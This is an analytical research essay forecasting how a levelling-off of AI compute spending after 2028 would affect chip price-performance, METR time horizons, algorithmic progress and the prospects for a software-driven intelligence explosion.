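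The slowdown is larger when measured by training runs instead of the machines. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* finds that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, partly because runs have become longer, while training costs have grown 3.5× a year. If growth in training computing fell from 5× to 1.4× a year, an increase that now takes one year would take almost five.

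### What companies have built since

Nesov's forecast of computing power for 2026 was close. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that by November 2026 the site had the computing power of about 1.02 million H100 chips, compared with 1.1 million in the forecast. But the site cost $31.2 billion, more than the $22–28 billion Nesov expected.

With that cost, price-performance improved only about 1.2× a year between the 2024 system and Abilene. At that rate, the second 2,000-fold gain would take about 42 years instead of 22. This is weak evidence of a slowdown, because the two cost estimates use different methods and the next generation of sites looks much cheaper. Another OpenAI campus under construction nearby will cost $53 billion and have the computing power of 3.6 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*. That is less than half of Abilene's cost per unit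 of computing.

The forecast for 2028 now looks too high, at least for a single site. It implies the equivalent of 15 million H100s, about four times as many as at Shackelford or Meta's Hyperion campus, which Epoch AI expects to have 3.7 million by January 2028. At Shackelford's ratio of computing to power, 15 million would need about 5.8 gigawatts. The largest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* is a Microsoft campus in Wisconsin that will have about 2.3 gigawatts in 2028. Gigawatt-scale data centres take about two years to build, so a much larger one would have to start construction very soon to be ready in 2028.

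Growth at the largest sites may slow before spending levels off. Computing power at the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3× a year. The largest is now SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s by Epoch AI's count. Reaching Hyperion's 3.7 million in 14 months would be growth of 2.2× a year.

A lab could still train one model across several campuses. OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. If it tripled that every year, it would have 47 million by the end of 2028, and a system of Nesov's size would take a third of them.

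### If chip production keeps growing

One commenter on Nesov's post estimates growth from chips instead of dollars. A training system's computing power depends on how much silicon the world's factories turn into AI chips, how much computing each square millimetre does, and what share of the chips goes into that system. The commenter estimates that production was growing 1.65× a year, performance per square millimetre 1.35× and the share 1.5×, or about 3.3× combined. The share cannot rise for ever. Once it stops rising, the commenter expects production to grow 1.3× a year and performance 1.2×, so computing power would grow 1.56× a year and the second 2,000-fold gain would take 17 years.

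However, Nesov answered that silicon wafers, the discs from which chips are cut, are becoming more complicated to make, so their cost per unit of area probably won't fall. If the price per unit of area stays the same, buying 30 percent more chips each year means spending 30 percent more on them. Total AI investment growing at that rate would rise from 3.4 to 17.6 percent of US GDP in about seven years. The reply's growth rate of 1.56× could describe the first years after the boom slows, but at constant chip prices it is too fast once spending has levelled off.

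With Nesov's figure of 1.4× a year for price-performance, computing power could grow 1.56× a year if spending rose only about 11 percent a year. AI's share of GDP could then climb for two decades before it reached 17.6 percent. But if each square millimetre of chip does only 1.2 times as much computing each year, its price has to fall by 14 percent a year for price-performance to improve 1.4×. Chip makers could cut prices that fast for a few years, but they could hardly keep doing so for twenty.

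### Reserves that labs can use once

Several things would let research compute grow faster than spending and price-performance for a while. The simplest is that growth in the installed stock of computers lags behind growth in purchases. Worldwide, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5× a year. If that rate fell overnight to 1.4× and a quarter of the old computing power wore out each year, the stock would still grow 1.73× in the first year, 1.54× in the second and 1.47× in the third.

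Labs can also take computing power from other users. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only about 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. With Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs included, the share was about 38 percent, based on Epoch AI's median estimate for each lab and a world total equivalent to 16 million working H100s. If the five labs raised their share to 80 percent, they would roughly double their computing power with no increase in world supply.

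To raise their combined share of computing power, AI labs would have to outbid companies that earn good money from the same chips. Meta, for example, credits AI recommendations for much of a 30 percent rise in the time people spend on Instagram videos. Labs can also bid computing power away from each other, but this doesn't raise their combined share. Anthropic, for instance, is paying $1.25 billion a month for xAI's first Colossus data centre and part of the second.

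This reserve could be gone before spending levels off, because the labs' share is already rising quickly.

The same spending could also buy more computing if chip makers earned less profit. A second reply to Nesov's post estimates that data centres with Nvidia chips would cost 30 to 60 percent less if most of Nvidia's margin disappeared. Nesov calculated a similar upper limit. The servers in a large H100 cluster cost about $34,000 of the roughly $49,000 spent per chip, so if 90 percent of the server price were profit, removing it would save a little over 60 percent. A buyer would get about 2.5 times as much computing for the same money.

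Some companies have already used much of this reserve. According to Epoch AI, Google's TPU v6e delivers about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. The estimate compares what Google pays its manufacturing partners with what Nvidia charges its customers, so much of the difference is Nvidia's profit. A lab that rents TPUs also pays Google a margin, so it saves less.

Labs could also move chips from inference to research. If OpenAI raised research from half of its compute to 70 percent, it would have 1.4 times as much research compute. Anthropic could gain less, because it already spends most of its compute on research. But moving chips away from customers would reduce revenue, and as the industry matures, labs would probably shift chips toward inference instead. If research's share of compute fell from 50 to 25 percent, labs would lose two years of growth in research compute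 at 1.4× a year.

Finally, a lab can train a model for longer. Nesov's estimates assume that a run lasts three and a half months. Running the same chips for seven months would double the computing in the final training run, although it would not increase total research compute. Long runs are less attractive in a boom, because a lab that waits six months can start on a system almost twice as powerful. If systems improve only 1.4× a year, the system available after six months is only 18 percent more powerful, so longer runs become more attractive after a slowdown.

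If price-performance still improves 1.4× a year, a lab needs about another 2.5× a year from its reserves to keep its computing power growing 3.55× a year. The table shows how long each reserve could supply that.

| Reserve | Gain in computing | Keeps growth at 3.55× for |
|---|---|---|
| Five labs' share of world compute rises from about 40 to 80 percent | 2× | 9 months |
| Lower chip margins cut data-centre costs by 30–60 percent | 1.4–2.5× | 5–12 months |
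| Research rises from 50 to 70 percent of a lab's compute | 1.4× | 4 months |
| Final training runs last twice as long | 2× | 9 months |

Using all four reserves one after another would keep final training runs growing at the old pace for two to three years. Research compute, which doesn't benefit from longer runs, would keep growing at its old pace for about one and a half to two years. These estimates are generous because labs are already using some of the reserves while spending is still rising.

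### Whether chips would keep getting cheaper

Everything so far assumes that price-performance keeps improving at about 1.4× a year. Recent improvement has been slightly faster. Epoch AI finds that since 2023 the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49 percent more performance each year after inflation, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. Price-performance rose only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A dollar spent on a GB300 buys 37 times as much performance as a dollar spent on Nvidia's P100 did in 2016, which works out to about the same annual rate as the average since 2023.

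Chip makers have had to do more and more research to sustain this kind of progress. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors found in 2020 that each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research effort had to grow about 7 percent a year to keep the pace constant.

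If AI spending levels off, chip makers' sales stop growing quickly, and their research budgets may do the same. In a simple model of the possible effect, price-performance initially improves 1.4× a year, and each further improvement becomes harder to find at the rate Bloom and colleagues measured for Moore's law.

| Growth in chip research | Yearly improvement after 15 years | Time for a 2,000-fold gain at flat AI spending |
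|---|---|---|
| 7 percent a year | 1.40× | about 22 years |
| 3 percent a year | 1.26× | about 32 years |
| None | 1.18× | about 54 years |

The model is crude, because AI chips have also improved through better packaging and designs specialised for AI, and these gains may follow a different pattern from transistor counts. Nesov doubts that anyone can separate such one-time gains from the trend, since Moore's law probably consisted of many of them.

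The effect would also take years to appear, because new chip technology is slow to reach mass production. Research paid for by the present boom will still be improving chips in the early 2030s. Chip makers could keep raising their research budgets for some time after sales level off. Nvidia spent about 27 percent of its revenue on research in its 2023 financial year but only 10 percent in 2025, because revenue grew much faster than research spending. If its sales then stayed flat, it could increase research spending by 7 percent a year for a decade before the share reached 20 percent.

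Nvidia could afford this only while its margins stayed high. If competition forced it to cut prices, labs would get cheaper chips at once, but Nvidia would have less money to develop the next ones.

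## How slower compute growth would affect AI capabilities

If research compute grows 1.4× a year instead of 3.55×, growth in AI capabilities could eventually slow by about the same factor as the log growth rate of compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) gives the clearest argument for this. In its model, halving the log growth rate of research compute eventually halves the growth rate of capability, because both training runs and the search for better methods depend on compute.

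### Measuring capability in working time

They measure capability by the time horizon, a metric from METR, a research group that tests AI systems. METR estimates how long skilled people take to complete each of more than a hundred software tasks, then fits a curve that predicts an AI's chance of success from the length of the task. An AI with a 50 percent time horizon of two hours should succeed half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. Its 80 percent horizon is shorter, because it succeeds more often on shorter tasks. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works on them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

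*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which introduced the measure, found that the best models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, a growth rate of 3.3× a year. Growth has been faster recently. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which added more long tasks, put the doubling time at 196 days for 2019–2025, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

Part of this speed-up may be temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted a slower pace once reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success, made up a sizable share of compute spending. Part of the speed-up may also come from measuring progress by task length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks, while difficulty rises steadily outside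 that range. METR estimated time horizons of about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so models crossed this range between 2023 and early 2025.

The doubling time of METR’s time horizons is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how METR estimates human working times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. But a systematic error in those working times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. Long horizons are especially uncertain because METR has few tasks that the newest models fail.

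### From computing power to capability

Whitfill and colleagues start with two equations. In the first, capability depends on training compute and on how well the developer uses it:

> *Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*)

*Y* is the time horizon and *C* is the computing power used for training. *A* is an algorithmic multiplier. If *A* is 3, a training run achieves what would have taken three times as much computing power with the methods of some starting year. The product *A* × *C* is effective compute, which the function *F* converts into a time horizon.

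The second equation describes how methods improve:

> *dA*/*dt* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

Here *dA*/*dt* is the speed at which the multiplier rises, ∝ means "is proportional to", and *E* is the computing power used for experiments. The exponent λ measures how much running more experiments at once speeds up progress. Doubling *E* doubles the speed of progress if λ is 1, and raises it by 41 percent if λ is 0.5. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Economists call this equation an ideas production function, and Whitfill and colleagues took it from a 1995 paper by Charles Jones on economic growth.

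Suppose λ and β are both 1 and a lab runs the same number of experiments every year. The multiplier then rises by the same amount each year, from 1 to 2, 3 and 4, so its annual growth rate falls from 100 percent to 50 percent and then 33 percent. To keep doubling the multiplier every year, the lab would have to double the number of experiments it runs every year.

The main result follows in four steps, in which "growth" always means log growth:

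1. Effective compute is *A* × *C*, so its growth is the growth of *A* plus the growth of *C*.
2. Let ε be the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1 percent. The growth of *Y* is then ε × (growth of *C* + growth of *A*).
3. Dividing the second equation by *A* shows that the growth of *A* is proportional to *E*^λ ÷ *A*^β. This ratio settles down only when *A* grows at λ/β times the rate of *E*.
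4. If training and experiments each take a constant share of research compute, *C* and *E* both grow at the same rate as research compute, *R*.

Combining these steps gives:

> growth of *Y* = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of *R*

The two growth rates are proportional as long as ε, λ and β stay constant. Time horizons and OpenAI's research compute both grew at roughly steady rates up to 2025, so Whitfill and colleagues infer that ε has been constant.

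They estimate ε at about 0.45, which means that ten times as much effective compute multiplies the time horizon by 2.8. An earlier study of OpenAI put λ/β at about 0.95. With both values, research compute that grows 3.55× a year would double the horizon about every 7.4 months, close to the seven months METR observed. This agreement is encouraging but may be partly luck, since all three inputs are uncertain.

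### What happens to the doubling time

The doubling time lengthens by the ratio of the old log growth rate of compute to the new one. If compute growth slows from 3.55× to about 1.88× a year, its log growth rate halves, and a seven-month doubling time becomes 14 months. If compute growth slows to 1.4× a year, the log growth rate drops from 1.27 to 0.34, and the doubling time lengthens by a factor of 3.77, to about 26 months.

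| Yearly growth in research compute | Doubling time, starting from 7 months | Starting from 131 days | Starting from 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.55× | 7 months | 4.3 months | 2.9 months |
| 1.88× | 14 months | 9 months | 6 months |
| 1.56× | 20 months | 12 months | 8 months |
| 1.4× | 26 months | 16 months | 11 months |
| 1.2× | 49 months | 30 months | 20 months |

If the pace since 2024 is the right baseline, horizons would still double every 11 months even if compute growth slowed to 1.4×. But the last two columns apply the model to a speed-up in horizons that it can explain only if compute growth also sped up. If a one-time shift to reinforcement learning caused the speed-up, it will fade even if compute growth doesn't slow, and the first column is the best guide.

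The model also assumes that computing power is the only limit on research, which is doubtful now that AI does much of the work. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports METR's finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled, mostly because of AI.

Adding human researchers to the model changes the result only slightly. Whitfill and colleagues tried a version in which researchers account for about two-thirds of the input to algorithmic progress and compute accounts for the rest. OpenAI's staff has grown about 1.6× a year. If that continued while compute's growth rate halved, growth in time horizons would slow by about 45 percent instead of 50 percent.

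The difference is larger if compute growth falls to 1.4×. With the same values, the doubling time would rise from 7 months to about 19 months if staff kept growing 1.6× a year, but to about 31 months if staff stopped growing. A lab whose budget had levelled off could not keep hiring at the old rate for long, so counting staff as an input could make the projected slowdown worse.

### The test on Llama and Qwen models

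Whitfill and colleagues checked whether ε stays constant by comparing models that a developer had trained with the same methods but different amounts of compute. They used two open-weight families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. *A* is fixed within each family, so if ε is constant, a graph of log time horizon against log training compute should be a straight line for each family, with the same slope for both.

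Whitfill and colleagues fitted a single slope to 30 data points from several benchmarks, giving each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level. The fit had an R-squared of 0.906, where 1 would mean every point lay exactly on its line. But the trend flattened for the largest models. Meta had trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the larger models had less data relative to their size, which may explain the flattening. They therefore replaced each model's actual compute with the least compute that could have produced an equally good model under a standard formula, and R-squared rose to 0.949.

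This supports the first equation across a roughly 10,000-fold range of training compute, but it covers only two model families. Most of the horizons are estimated from other benchmarks, although Whitfill and colleagues ran the Llama models on METR's own tasks, less carefully than METR usually does.

The test cannot show whether the second equation is right, because methods didn't change within a family. This is a serious gap, since in the model better algorithms provide about half the growth in effective compute. If algorithms kept improving at the old rate while compute growth fell to 1.4×, the doubling time would rise from 7 months to about 11, rather than 26.

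### How far milestones slip

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projection of its compute spending up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that the price of computing would keep falling at its 2018–2025 rate and that compute would keep growing after 2030 at its 2029–2030 rate. On this path, OpenAI's compute grows at close to its historical pace until about 2028, then more slowly.

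| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks at 50 percent reliability | 2 years |
| One-month tasks at 50 percent reliability | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks at 80 percent reliability | 7 years |

A slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the progress they require happens after it begins. If the doubling time rises from 7 months to 26, each remaining doubling takes 19 months longer, so a milestone five doublings away is delayed by almost eight years. AI needs more doublings to complete a task with 80 percent reliability than with 50 percent, so the slowdown delays the 80 percent milestone more.

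OpenAI's projection is now more than a year old, and the labs have spent more on compute in 2026 than they expected even in April. Larger spending plans would bring the milestones forward, but they wouldn't change the pace after the slowdown. If a lab had twice as much research compute when growth fell to 1.4× a year, it would reach every later milestone about two years sooner. Each extra year of growth at 3.55× would bring later milestones forward by about 2.8 years, because compute would grow as much in that year as in 3.8 years at 1.4×.

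The starting point has also changed. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. That is more than twice the five hours of Claude Opus 4.5, which came out two and a half months earlier. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

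The next table starts from a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026. Under its assumptions, compute growth falls from 3.55× to 1.4× a year at the end of 2028 and horizons respond immediately.

| Tasks at 50 percent reliability | 7-month doubling, no slowdown | 7-month doubling, slowdown | 131-day doubling, no slowdown | 131-day doubling, slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (170 hours) | 2028 | 2028 | 2027 | 2027 |
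| One working year (2,000 hours) | 2030 | 2034 | 2028 | 2028 |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 2032 | 2041 | 2029 | 2032 |

The four-year delay to one-month tasks disappears, because AI would reach them before compute slowed even with a doubling time of seven months. One-year tasks would be delayed by four years at this slower pace, but not at the faster one. The result is therefore sensitive to the current trend, and METR may not be able to measure such long horizons. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that the models' abilities were already getting harder to measure.

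Milestones in real work could come much later than milestones on benchmarks. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, while most jobs depend on context and on other people. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80 percent reliability, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizons and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison is rough, partly because some of the internal tasks may have been impossible.

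A factor of 33 is about five doublings. AI would need three years to make up that difference if horizons doubled every seven months, but 11 years if they doubled every 26 months. An AI that could do a month's work on a benchmark before the slowdown might take until the late 2030s to do the same in an ordinary company. A slowdown would also make measurement error matter more. If METR's horizons are 2.3 times too long, AI would reach a given milestone about eight months later than projected at the old pace, and more than two and a half years later at the new one.

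### If extra computing buys less than before

All these delay estimates assume that each tenfold increase in effective compute multiplies the time horizon by the same factor. The flattening among the largest Llama and Qwen models could mean that this factor shrinks as models grow. When Whitfill and colleagues fitted a curve instead of a straight line, it matched the data better, with an R-squared of 0.972, and the estimated delay in reaching one-week tasks rose from two years to seven. They therefore treat their main forecasts as a lower bound on the delay if returns diminish and an upper bound if returns increase.

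A shortage of text is one reason to expect diminishing returns. Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* estimates how much text a sparse model, in which only a small part of the network works on each token, would ideally need. A model trained on the largest system of 2026 would need about 400 trillion tokens, and one trained on the system Nesov projected for 2028 would need 1,400 trillion. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, held roughly 240 trillion before 2023, and much of that is of poor quality.

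Developers can repeat text about five times with little loss, but further repetition adds less and less. In 2028 they might have to use the same 100 trillion good tokens 14 times. A second 2,000-fold increase in training compute, spread over the two decades after 2028, would therefore probably improve models less than the first did.

Labs can avoid some of this by training on video, on text written by AI, or through reinforcement learning. Nesov doubted in 2025 that reinforcement learning created many new abilities, since a base model could sometimes solve as many problems as the trained one when given hundreds of attempts. Time horizons have grown faster since then, so this pessimistic view now looks weaker. But most of reinforcement learning's clear successes are in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

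### How long a slowdown takes to show

Capabilities would keep improving quickly for a while after compute growth slowed, because researchers would still have unused ideas and a large stock of chips to test them on. The formula that links horizon growth to compute growth describes the long-run rate, after algorithmic progress has adjusted to the slowdown.

If compute growth suddenly fell from 3.55× to 1.4× a year, training compute would immediately grow more slowly, but algorithms would at first improve as fast as before. With λ/β at 0.95, the horizon's doubling time would rise from 7 months to about 11, then climb gradually towards 26 months as new ideas became harder to find.

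How gradually algorithmic progress slows depends on λ. If research compute stopped growing altogether, the model implies that algorithmic progress would fall to half its earlier rate after 1 ÷ (λ × 1.27) years, where 1.27 is the earlier log growth rate of compute. That is about nine months if λ is 1, and two years if λ is 0.4. Whitfill and colleagues ignore this delay because algorithms adjust within months when compute is growing quickly. Their forecasts may therefore show progress slowing somewhat too early.

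A commenter on Nesov's post guessed, with low confidence, that if labs stopped adding computing power and staff, the pace of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve. In the model, that corresponds to a λ between about 0.26 and 0.4, so doubling experimental compute would speed up algorithmic progress by only 20 to 32 percent. The commenter also argued that labs would learn to use their existing chips and people better once they no longer had to expand.

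New models also lag behind new computers. A lab needs time to get a much larger training run working and to find data for it, so some of the benefit of chips installed in 2028 would appear only in 2029 or 2030. The commenter therefore expected that if compute growth slowed sharply by 2029, the slowdown in AI progress would not be obvious until 2031 or 2032. Two years of rapid progress after spending levelled off would not be evidence that capabilities had stopped depending on compute.

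### The yearly chance of a breakthrough

Nobody knows how much computing power AI needs to gain a particular ability, such as running a company or doing original science without help. A forecaster can still estimate the chance that AI will gain the ability with each tenfold increase in research compute. This chance might be 30 percent, for example, if AI doesn't have the ability yet.

| | Compute grows 3.55× a year | Compute grows 1.4× a year |
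|---|---|---|
| Time for a tenfold increase | 1.8 years | 6.8 years |
| Chance of gaining the ability each year | 18% | 5% |
| Time until the chance reaches half | 3.5 years | 13 years |

AI then has a 44 percent chance of gaining the ability during three more years of fast growth, and the ten slow years that follow add only 23 percentage points. If AI still lacks the ability when compute growth slows, a forecaster should move the expected date much later, perhaps by decades, as Nesov argued for the most important thresholds.

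The fall would be smaller if some breakthroughs needed no extra compute. With an added 2 percent yearly chance of such a breakthrough, the fall would be from 19 to 7 percent instead of from 18 to 5 percent. The lag in algorithms would also spread the fall over several years.

Slower compute growth may come too late to delay some AI capabilities. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that AI will outperform the best human researchers at AI research in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slow development. If this forecast is right, AI will reach that level before lending, revenue or chip manufacturing imposes a lasting limit on compute.

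### Progress in cost and use

The cost of reaching an existing level of capability would keep falling. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that better algorithms have recently cut the computing needed for a given time horizon by a factor of about 3.5 a year, with a 95 percent interval of 1.9 to 37. If the amount of computing a dollar buys also grows 1.4× a year, the cost of training a model of fixed ability falls by a factor of almost five each year. After the slowdown, algorithms would eventually improve only about 1.4× a year, but combined with cheaper computing, this would still cut the cost nearly in half each year.

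Cheaper computing also lets customers buy better results from the same model. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes large gains on mathematics, software and science problems from letting models use more computing before they answer. If a difficult legal analysis cost $1,000 of computing and was worth $200 to the client, nobody would buy it. With computing per dollar growing 1.4× a year, the cost would fall below $200 in about five years, even if the model never improved.

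Companies would also have more time to adapt their work to AI. Models do worse on real work than on benchmarks partly because they lack context, such as past decisions, customer records and unwritten rules. A company can often supply that context without waiting for a better model. But companies have little reason to rebuild their systems around the current model if a much stronger one comes out every few months. If models improved more slowly, the rebuilt systems would stay useful for longer, and AI could keep spreading through the economy well after progress in capabilities had slowed.

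## Whether better algorithms and automated research could replace more spending

A levelling off in spending would matter much less if labs could improve AI without more computing power, and to some extent they already do. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, including some that advanced the frontier. Outsiders had usually guessed higher. But Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

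A run of 10²⁶ operations is cheap for a frontier lab. An Nvidia H100 working at 40 percent of its peak speed does about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so the run would take about 70 million chip-hours. At $2.50 an hour, that costs roughly $175 million, about 1 percent of what Anthropic will probably spend on research compute this year.

The figure includes reinforcement learning as well as the earlier stages of training, according to the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). But Nesov replied there that "most" still allows for Anthropic's largest models to have used more. OpenAI also seems to rely on bigger training runs. Our World in Data, using Epoch AI's database, puts GPT-6 Astra at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, the highest estimate for any model. But outsiders overestimated Anthropic's training compute, so they may have overestimated OpenAI's too.

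### How fast algorithms improve

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts many benchmarks on a single scale and estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), from the research institute GovAI, pools four other estimates and gets a much lower figure. One of the four, by Gundlach and colleagues, uses the prices of open-weight models to infer how much computing it takes to run a model that reaches a fixed score on graduate-level science questions.

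| Estimate | Computing needed for | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Training to a given level across many benchmarks | 6× |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Training to a given time horizon | 3.5× (1.9–37×) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Running a model at a given science score | 3.2× |
| Tadepalli | Pooled estimate | 2.5× (1.5–7.5×) |

If training compute grew 3.55× a year, algorithms would account for 59 percent of the growth in effective compute at the sixfold rate, but only 42 percent at the pooled rate. Kaplan, who has seen Anthropic's internal data, used the word "dominated," which fits 59 percent better than 42 percent.

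OpenAI's data also point to large gains from new methods. In November 2026 the company published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training.

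*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) finds that pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. The test data came from OpenAI's own code and the sample was small, so part of the change could be an artefact. The loss alone also doesn't show whether the improvement came from better methods or larger training runs.

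### The experiments behind the algorithms

Kaplan's two claims are compatible because labs find better algorithms by running experiments. Suppose a lab spends $900 million on trials and finds a method that lets a $100 million training run match one that used to cost $400 million. Anyone who looks only at final runs will see a fourfold gain from algorithms and no growth in compute. But the lab spent $1 billion in total, and without the $900 million in trials it might not have found the method. Competitors can copy the method for much less, but someone still has to pay for the experiments that lead to the next one.

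It is hard to tell from past data how much algorithmic progress depends on compute, because algorithms improved while research compute was growing quickly. To find out, researchers would need a long period in which compute did not grow, and no frontier lab has had one.

A small team spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI, and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

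Training compute is only part of research compute, however. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a lab whose researchers become more productive will also give them more chips for experiments. The argument uses a simple formula from another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt:

> pace of algorithmic progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

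Doubling both labour and compute doubles the pace of progress, and compute accounts for 45 percent of the gain. If compute stays fixed, labour has to grow 3.5-fold to double the pace. Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration once the extra chips are counted.

A simpler explanation may be that Anthropic had the same one-time speed-up as OpenAI, a year later. In the LessWrong thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Coding agents were too weak then to have caused that. If Anthropic's speed-up was of the same kind, its current pace is poor evidence that AI has begun to replace compute or people in research, and there is less reason to expect another doubling.

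### When progress would sustain itself

If AI did all AI research, progress might keep accelerating even if labs bought no more chips. Researchers call this a software-driven intelligence explosion. Whether it happens depends on how quickly software improvements get harder to find.

Suppose a lab has a fixed number of chips and AI does all its research. When better algorithms make the AI twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But the lab has already used up the easiest ideas, so the next doubling takes more work. If each doubling takes 1.8 times as much work as the last, twice as many researchers finish it in 90 percent of the time. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes 10.8 and the third 9.7, and ten doublings take six and a half years. If each doubling instead takes 2.2 times as much work as the last, the second takes 13.2 months and the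 third 14.5, and ten doublings take 16 years.

Progress on fixed chips speeds up only if each doubling of efficiency takes less than twice as much work as the one before. Economists express this condition as a return, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. Progress speeds up if the return is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Estimates that Tadepalli collected include 0.83 for chess programs and 1.89 for language models.

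The example assumes that twice as many researchers do research twice as fast. In practice, they also need chips to test their ideas, and the number of chips is fixed. The next table still assumes that each doubling takes 1.8 times as much work as the last, and changes only how much the extra researchers help.

| How labour and experiments combine | Research speed when AI researchers double | Length of successive doublings, in months |
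|---|---|---|
| Only labour matters | 2× | 12, 10.8, 9.7 |
| Greenblatt's formula | 1.46× | 12, 14.8, 18.1 |
| Every researcher needs a fixed amount of compute | 1× | 12, 21.6, 38.9 |

AI researchers could make up for scarce chips by choosing better experiments, predicting the results of some without running them, or testing ideas on smaller models. But a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and sometimes a lab can find out only by training the large one. Published estimates don't settle how far labour can replace compute. Whitfill and Wu's estimates, which Tadepalli cites, range from the two being needed in fixed proportions to one easily replacing the other.

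### Why AI must become cheaper as well as more capable

Most models of an intelligence explosion treat research labour as a single quantity, so in these models enough copies of a weak AI can replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year students could replace the researcher who led the development of the first GPT models. The paper therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, how much research a given amount of compute produces on those tasks.

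Neither making AI more efficient nor extending it to more research tasks is enough alone. Suppose research consists of 100 equally large, essential tasks and AI can do 90 of them. If AI did those 90 at no cost, people could concentrate on the other ten, but research would go at most ten times as fast. If AI instead learned the last ten tasks without becoming more efficient, the lab could run no more AI researchers on its chips than before, and would have to spread them over more work.

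Tadepalli estimates a return for each:

- Efficiency has grown about 2.5× a year while research staff grew about 2.4×. In logs that is 0.92 divided by 0.86, a return of 1.07, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 2.52.
- The return on capability is 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22. Tadepalli infers it from METR's time horizons and the lengths of METR's tasks, which imply that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before.

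Both returns exceed 1 in 49 percent of 200,000 simulations, and efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80 percent. Tadepalli warns that the 49 percent is not a forecast, because it depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. The result depends mostly on how fast efficiency improves. An explosion occurs in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth, compared with 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth.

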